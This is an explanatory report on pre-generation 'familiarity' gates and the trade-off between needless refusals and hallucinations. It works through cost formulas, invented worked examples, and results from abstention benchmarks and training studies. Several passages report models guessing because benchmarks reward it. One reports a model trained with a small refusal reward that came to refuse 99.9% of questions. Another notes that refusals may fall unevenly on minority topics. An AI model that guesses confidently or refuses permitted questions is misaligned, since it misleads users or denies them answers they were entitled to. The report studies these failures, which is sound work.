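Each question in Concept-7 is about the concept it names, so its refusal rates are weak evidence about prompts where the name hardly matters. Such prompts are common in ordinary use.

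A user may define the new term in the prompt: "Beyfortus is an antibody that protects infants against RSV. Write a one-sentence reminder for parents whose baby is due to receive it." The prompt contains all the information the model needs, but SELF-FAMILIARITY tests the word "Beyfortus" by itself and gives it the same low score it would get without the definition. The score would also stay low if an operator added search results about the drug and ran the test again on the expanded prompt.

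A probe that reads the whole prompt, such as Miftakhova and Zaytsev's, can take a user's definition into account. Another option would be to include that definition when asking the model to explain the concept. The model could then copy the definition, so the score would partly measure reading instead of stored knowledge, but the task requires the model to read the definition anyway.

Translation, editing and fiction often require no facts about the names in a prompt. A model can translate "Dr Ovanel will see you at noon" into French without knowing anything about Dr Ovanel, and a user who requests a bedtime story about a dragon called Ostrimel wants the model to invent the details. An operator could train a probe on the task itself, as Ji and colleagues did for translation, although their probe was no use for question answering. An operator could instead classify each request first and use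 the gate only for requests that depend on facts about the named things. Mistakes by the classifier would then cause the system to answer some requests it should withhold and withhold some it should answer.

An unusual spelling can make a familiar concept look unfamiliar. Suppose a user asks who composed the opera "Yevgeny Onyegin". The model may recognise Tchaikovsky's opera and explain it correctly, but when it names the opera from the masked explanation, it will be much more likely to produce the usual English title, "Eugene Onegin". The search must include the user's spelling in its output, which lowers the familiarity score.

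Luo and colleagues left ambiguous and "fuzzy" names to future work. Correcting the spelling before the test would help with the opera, but it could also turn an invented name into a famous one. A corrector would probably change "Michael Joordan" to "Michael Jordan", and the test would then let the model answer a question about a person who may not exist.

An unfamiliar name may also have nothing to do with the question. For example, a user might write, "My neighbour Tobiah Wrenfield says sound can travel through a vacuum. Is he right?" The recogniser skips ordinary nouns, so the neighbour's name is the only concept left to score. Its low score determines the verdict, even though most models can answer the physics question.

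Luo and colleagues suggest that the program may need to assess everything a prompt mentions when extraction fails or the relationships are complex, which would take much longer. For this prompt, that would add "sound" and "vacuum" to the average, but the ranking by rarity would probably still give the neighbour's name more than half the weight. A better rule would ignore names that don't affect the answer. The system could find them by replacing each name with a general description, such as "my neighbour", and comparing the model's answers to the two versions, but then it would have to generate answers before the gate decided whether to allow one.

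## How should needless refusals be weighed against hallucinations?

The operator of a gate has to decide how many right answers to give up for each false one avoided. Blocking every answer would prevent all hallucinations and blocking none would avoid all needless refusals, but a useful gate has to block some answers and allow others.

### Four outcomes, two rates

Each prompt ends in one of four ways.

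| | The model's answer is right, or would have been | The model's answer is wrong, or would have been |
|---|---|---|
| The gate lets the model answer | Useful answer | Hallucination |
| The gate withholds the answer | Needless refusal | Prevented hallucination |

Nguyen and colleagues use a similar scheme of true and false "commitments" and "abstentions", but they sort questions by whether anyone could answer them from the information available. A wrong answer to an answerable question therefore still counts as a true commitment. An operator needs to know whether this model would have been right. To find out, the operator has to let it answer every prompt in a test set, including those the gate would normally stop, and mark the results.

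Two rates summarise the outcomes:

coverage = prompts answered / all prompts

error rate = wrong answers given / prompts answered

Neither the rate of needless refusals nor the rate of hallucinations is enough to judge a model by itself. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an imaginary model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison of two methods measures their error rates at the same coverage (the share of questions answered).

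### When does answering pay?

Choosing how much coverage to give up requires a price for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstention earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of

p − c(1 − p).

This is above 0 when p(1 + c) > c, so answering pays when

p > c/(1 + c).

If c is 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The required chance of being right rises to 75% when c is 3 and to 90% when c is 9. By this measure, the bold model in the last example is better than the cautious one unless c exceeds about 8.4.

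The rule holds only if a refusal does no harm. If a refusal loses the user d points, perhaps because they have to look elsewhere, answering is the better choice when p > (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and d = 1, the required chance drops from 75% to 50%.

A gate can't apply this rule directly to a familiarity score, because the score isn't a probability of being right. SELF-FAMILIARITY sets its threshold without regard to c.

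The operator first has to calibrate the score by finding out how often the model is right at each level. To do this, the operator takes a set of prompts with known answers, groups them by score, and counts the right answers in each group. Suppose 400 prompts score between 0.80 and 0.85, and the model answers 248 of them correctly. The estimated chance of a right answer in that group is 62%, plus or minus about five points. The gate should let such prompts through if c is 1 and withhold the answers if c is 3.

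Calibration needs labeled examples, as training a probe does. The estimates also hold only while users send the same mix of prompts as the test set contains.

### The same gate with two groups of users

An invented example shows how much the mix of familiar and unfamiliar prompts matters. A system receives 10,000 prompts. The model correctly answers 90% of those about familiar concepts and 10% of those about unfamiliar ones. The gate stops 80% of the unfamiliar prompts and 20% of the familiar ones, regardless of whether the model would have answered correctly.

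Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 prompts are unfamiliar. Without the gate, the model gives 6,300 + 300 = 6,600 right answers and 700 + 2,700 = 3,400 wrong ones. The gate lets through 5,600 familiar prompts, of which the model gets 5,040 right, and 600 unfamiliar ones, of which it gets 60 right. That leaves 5,100 right answers and 1,100 wrong ones. The gate therefore prevents 2,300 hallucinations and causes 1,500 needless refusals, so it is worth using if 2,300c > 1,500, where c is the harm of one hallucination relative to one needless refusal.

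The next table compares this with a system whose users ask about unfamiliar things much less often.

| | 3,000 unfamiliar prompts | 500 unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the gate | 6,600 | 8,600 |
| Right answers with the gate | 5,100 | 6,850 |
| Wrong answers without the gate | 3,400 | 1,400 |
| Wrong answers with the gate | 1,100 | 850 |
| Coverage with the gate | 62% | 77% |
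| Error rate without the gate | 34% | 14% |
| Error rate with the gate | 18% | 11% |
| The gate pays if c exceeds | 0.65 | 3.2 |

The model and the gate are the same in both columns, but a wrong answer has to be about five times as harmful to justify the gate when 500 prompts are unfamiliar as when 3,000 are. With 500, the gate stops 1,900 familiar prompts and only 400 unfamiliar ones, so the model would have answered 76% of the stopped prompts correctly. With 3,000, it would have answered 39% of them correctly. If an operator calibrated the gate on one group of users and then applied it to the other, a low score would indicate a quite different chance of a wrong answer.

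Under the decision rule, withholding a group of answers is better than giving them when the model's average chance of being right on them is below c/(1 + c). If that chance is 39%, withholding is better when c is above 0.65. If it is 76%, c must be above 3.2.

For any share u of unfamiliar prompts, this gate's break-even cost is

c = (0.18 − 0.10u) / (0.02 + 0.70u).

If 1% of prompts are unfamiliar, the gate is worth using only when c exceeds 6.6. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the gate is worth using only when more than 20% of prompts are unfamiliar.

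An operator with few unfamiliar prompts might do better with a lower threshold. Suppose this lenient setting stops only 60% of unfamiliar prompts, but also only 4% of familiar ones. With 500 unfamiliar prompts, it prevents 308 hallucinations and causes 372 needless refusals, so it does more good than harm if c, the harm of a hallucination relative to that of a needless refusal, exceeds about 1.2. The strict setting is better than the lenient one only if c exceeds 5.7. With 3,000 unfamiliar prompts, the strict setting is better once c exceeds 1.6.

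The gate's invented error rates are reasonable, if slightly pessimistic, given that SELF-FAMILIARITY on Vicuna blocked an estimated 19% of familiar prompts and let through 8% of unfamiliar ones. The assumption that the gate stops familiar prompts at random is probably pessimistic too. A familiar concept with a low score may be one the model has learned only partly, in which case its answer is more likely than usual to be wrong and withholding it does less harm. But the 10% and 90% success rates are entirely made up, and the results are sensitive to them. The gate is harder to justify if the model gets half of the unfamiliar prompts right, for example because many need only a yes or no.

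### Tests that reward guessing

Many popular tests of language models in effect set c to 0. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. The required chance c/(1 + c) is then 0, so a model should always guess. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, naming a random date still gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations survive the later stages of training because developers try to raise scores on benchmarks that favour guessing over abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking scale might still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They think adding a few hallucination tests won't remove the incentive to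 guess, because the many ordinary tests will outweigh them.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, shows how accuracy can mislead by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is more accurate by two percentage points, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model scores higher when c exceeds 0.04. However, it was still wrong on 54% of the questions it answered. If c is 1, it scores −4 points per hundred questions, which is worse than refusing every question.

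Kalai and colleagues also trace guessing to an earlier cause. In its main training stage, before anyone tunes it as an assistant, a model learns to imitate the text it reads. The researchers compare producing a valid statement with the task of classifying statements as valid or not, and prove that the error rates of the two are linked:

(rate of false output) ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − (valid replies / false replies) − δ.

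δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and should be small after this stage. A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the middle term is also small. The model can't classify dates it has never seen, so it must produce errors.

In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Even facts about famous people can be rare, such as the weekday of Marie Curie's thesis defence.

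A finished system can still avoid hallucinating despite this result. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would answer only a tiny fraction of questions.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each test question, much as the I-CALM prompts state the rewards for answering and abstaining. If the question tells the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which is the decision rule solved for c. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

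A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025. The models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Unlike a pre-generation gate, this safeguard checks finished answers, but it involves the same trade-off between needless refusals and hallucinations.

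The published scores for penalties of 0 and 1 are enough to work out how many right answers each model lost and how many wrong ones it avoided. The next table gives these numbers for questions asked without a stated penalty. All columns except the last are percentages of the questions.

| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard | The safeguard pays if c exceeds |
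|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 0.3 |

The safeguard is worthwhile for all four models even if the penalty for a wrong answer is only about half the credit for a right one. But it lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it only by accuracy would reject it.

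When the question included the rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including 0. At a penalty of 0, the model is instructed never to abstain, so the safeguard picks the better of two answers instead of withholding one. Including the rule also reversed the ranking of OpenAI's two small models, because GPT-5-mini guessed more when told to and then beat o4-mini on accuracy.

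The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question. An operator therefore can't rely on these models to apply a stated value of c. GPT-4o also followed stated thresholds loosely in the Google DeepMind experiments.

The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty, so a good assistant would have to judge the stakes itself. They note that a made-up acronym is less harmful than a false claim about how many people an elevator can carry. If one system handles both kinds of question, a gate would also have to account for the stakes, and the operator would need to set a separate threshold for each kind.

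### Benchmarks that count abstentions

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether models decline questions that have no reliable answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use two of its categories: "answer unknown", where nobody has documented or agreed on an answer, and "false premise", where the question assumes something untrue. They measure abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines.

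Luo, Wang and colleagues cite AbstentionBench and another large review as evidence that models still abstain poorly on many kinds of unanswerable question, and they cite AbstentionBench's finding that further training can make abstention worse. Nguyen and colleagues cite evaluations in which larger models and longer reasoning don't reliably solve the problem. In an early result from OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left questions unattempted more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did, and the company suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise what it doesn't know. Those were factual questions with known answers, though, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings on unanswerable questions.

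Recall doesn't count needless refusals, so a model that declined every question would have a recall of 100%. Recall should therefore be reported with the share of answerable questions that the model declines. A good familiarity check also wouldn't raise recall much on these categories. For example, Luo, Wang and colleagues include a question about how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. Nobody knows the answer, but the concepts in the question are all familiar.

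*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the trade-off an operator faces, because it counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. Artificial Analysis, the company behind it, originally used 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools or supporting text. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The score penalises wrong answers but not refusals, which amounts to setting c to 1.

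Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't fully right, including abstentions. Carbon's rate of 11% means that 11% of those responses were wrong answers, not that 11% of the answers a user sees are wrong. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures give a rough breakdown for the two models.

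| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Abstained or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Points per hundred questions if c = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Points per hundred questions if c = 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 is more useful if c is below about 0.5, and Carbon is more useful above that. The gap grows quickly as errors become more harmful. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on net score, however, and together these facts imply that it got fewer than half of the questions right. Its coverage was therefore much lower than Fable 5.1's, which is worth accepting only if errors are very harmful.

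Carbon already abstains often enough that only about 7% of its answers are wrong, leaving out partly right answers. A separate gate could prevent few further hallucinations on such questions, so even a small share of needless refusals might outweigh the benefit.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train the model to decline instead of adding a gate. An early method, R-Tuning (2024), tests a model on its training questions. It then labels the questions beyond the model's knowledge with "I don't know" and trains the model on the result. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out, preparing the labels takes a lot of computation, and the labels describe only the version of the model that was tested.

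More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes high-reward answers more likely. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for an abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters this way on three sets of factual questions, and repeated the training with abstention rewards of 0.5 and −0.5.

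According to the decision rule, coverage should differ greatly between these versions. If abstention earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. The required chance is 75% with a reward of 0.5, 50% with a reward of 0 and 25% with a reward of −0.5. But coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% of TriviaQA questions. A hospital and a quiz app that used the same trained model would get nearly the same coverage, even if their values of c were very different.

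A confidence score with an adjustable threshold avoids this problem, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked whether it also costs accuracy. They start from an exact breakdown of the error rate. If k is coverage and r₀ is the model's original error rate, then

error rate = r₀/k − G − ((1 − k)/k) × D.

G is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the invented example with 3,000 unfamiliar prompts, r₀ is 0.34, k is 0.62, and D is 2,300/3,800, or 0.61. G is 0 because a gate doesn't change any answers. The formula gives 0.18, as before.

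On average, D was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy applied to the untrained models at the same coverage. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing what to withhold. Its advantage came from G, which averaged 5.1%, so the training had mostly taught the models to answer better.

The researchers then trained the models only to answer correctly and used a separate score to decide which answers to withhold. The next table gives error rates at matched coverage, averaged over the nine combinations.

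| Method | Error rate at R-Tuning's coverage | Error rate at TruthRL's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Training to abstain | 29.0% | 26.9% |
| Untrained model with a probe | 24.8% | 31.5% |
| Model trained for accuracy, with a probe | 20.9% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning did worse than adding a probe to the untrained model. Training for accuracy and then using a probe had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, with an average lead of 1.5 points. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. The stronger argument for a separate score is therefore that an operator can adjust it after training, since its advantage in errors is small.

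The probe in this study judged a finished answer. A gate that judges the prompt can also have an adjustable threshold, but its D would probably be lower.

Rewarding refusals during training can also make a model refuse almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia over several steps before answering. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With no reward for refusing, the model refused 1.7% of questions and got 49.3% right. With a refusal reward of 0.05, it refused 99.9% and got none right.

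By the decision rule, a reward of 0.05 for refusing should make the model refuse only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Training probably never got that far. Early on, the model's searches nearly always fail and earn nothing, while every refusal earns 0.05, so training reinforces refusal. Once every attempt is a refusal, all attempts earn the same reward, and the model can no longer learn that a successful search would earn twenty times as much.

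The collapse happened only when reinforcement learning started from scratch. When the model had first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model, a refusal reward of 0.20 produced a refusal rate of 23.9%. With no refusal reward, the rate was 1.2%. This is direct evidence for part of Kalai and colleagues' argument, since the same model guessed much more when it was not rewarded for abstaining.

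Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tried a reward that depends on the question. If the model's estimated chance of answering correctly is p, the basic refusal reward is

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that the paper calls "courage". With γ = 0.2, refusing earns about 0.37 on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. A further adjustment raises or lowers the reward if the model refuses too rarely or too often overall.

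The next table compares the results for the model that had first learned from worked searches. The break-even figures come from the published rates.

| Refusal reward | Right | Wrong | Refused | Pays, compared with no reward, if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | – |
| Fixed at 0.20 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 0.39 |
| Depends on the question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 0.15 |

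The two rewards prevented nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the one that depended on the question prevented far fewer right ones. Lowering that reward's γ setting from 1 to 0.125 reduced refusals from 38.3% to 12.5%. This suggests that the choice of reward can affect how often a trained model answers, although a developer still has to retrain the model to change that rate.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that refusals could fall unevenly on users. Models tend to have less information about minority cultures and languages with little text online, so people who ask about them may keep getting refusals. A familiarity gate carries the same risk, and an average over all prompts would hide it. An operator can check by measuring coverage and needless refusals separately for each group of users or topics.

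Small changes to training data can also shift how often a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues selected the 2.5% of training examples estimated to be most relevant to abstention and rewrote only the responses. Replacing the responses with abstentions raised recall on unanswerable questions in all four models tested, and replacing them with direct answers lowered it. An operator who fine-tunes a model for another purpose should therefore remeasure its refusals and recalibrate any gate.

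### What can a system do besides refuse?

A needless refusal costs less if the system does something useful instead of stopping. Suppose the alternative is worth v points on average, where a plain refusal is worth 0. Answering directly then pays when

p > (c + v)/(1 + c).

With c = 3 and v = 0.6, the required chance of a correct answer rises from 75% to 90%. The system can be stricter because stopping a prompt the model would have answered correctly now loses less than a full point.

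Instead of refusing, the system could search for an answer whenever the gate stops a prompt. In the invented example with 500 unfamiliar prompts, suppose the search leads to a right answer 70% of the time and otherwise to a refusal, and the delay subtracts 0.1 points. Each stopped prompt is then worth 0.6 points on average, and the gate is worth using if c, the penalty for a wrong answer, exceeds about 0.7, compared with 3.2 without search.

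A search can also lead to a wrong answer. If that happens 10% of the time, and the system refuses in the remaining 20%, v becomes 0.6 − 0.1c and the gate is worth using if c exceeds about 1.2. In this example, with c = 3, the gate is worth using to decide when to search but not to refuse prompts. Over the 10,000 prompts, it earns 4,990 points with search and 4,300 with plain refusals, compared with 4,400 for letting the model answer everything without search and 3,000 for searching on every prompt.

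Real searches can fail much more often than that. Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained a search model without a useful refusal reward, and it was wrong on 43.6% of questions even though it could consult Wikipedia. The questions were difficult and required combining several facts, but the result shows that a search system also needs a way to abstain.

A system that uses search is no longer zero-resource as a whole, although the gate can still decide without outside facts. An operator who chose this kind of gate because the system has no outside access can't use search.

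A clarifying question needs no source except the user, and it works best when the prompt is unclear, not when the model lacks a fact. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different invented answers. Asking where the user had seen the abbreviation could have narrowed the possibilities. Under OpenAI's published guidelines, asking for clarification is likewise better than giving a confident answer that may be wrong. But if a user asks what Beyfortus treats and the model doesn't know, a clarifying question would only delay the refusal, because the prompt is already clear.

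The system could also pass the prompt to another model, such as a larger one that takes more computation or one trained on medical text. This helps only if the second model can supply facts that the first can't. An obscure name may be unfamiliar to both, so the second model also needs a check that withholds its answer when concepts are unfamiliar. If the second model does recognize the name, it arguably counts as an outside source of facts, like a search engine.
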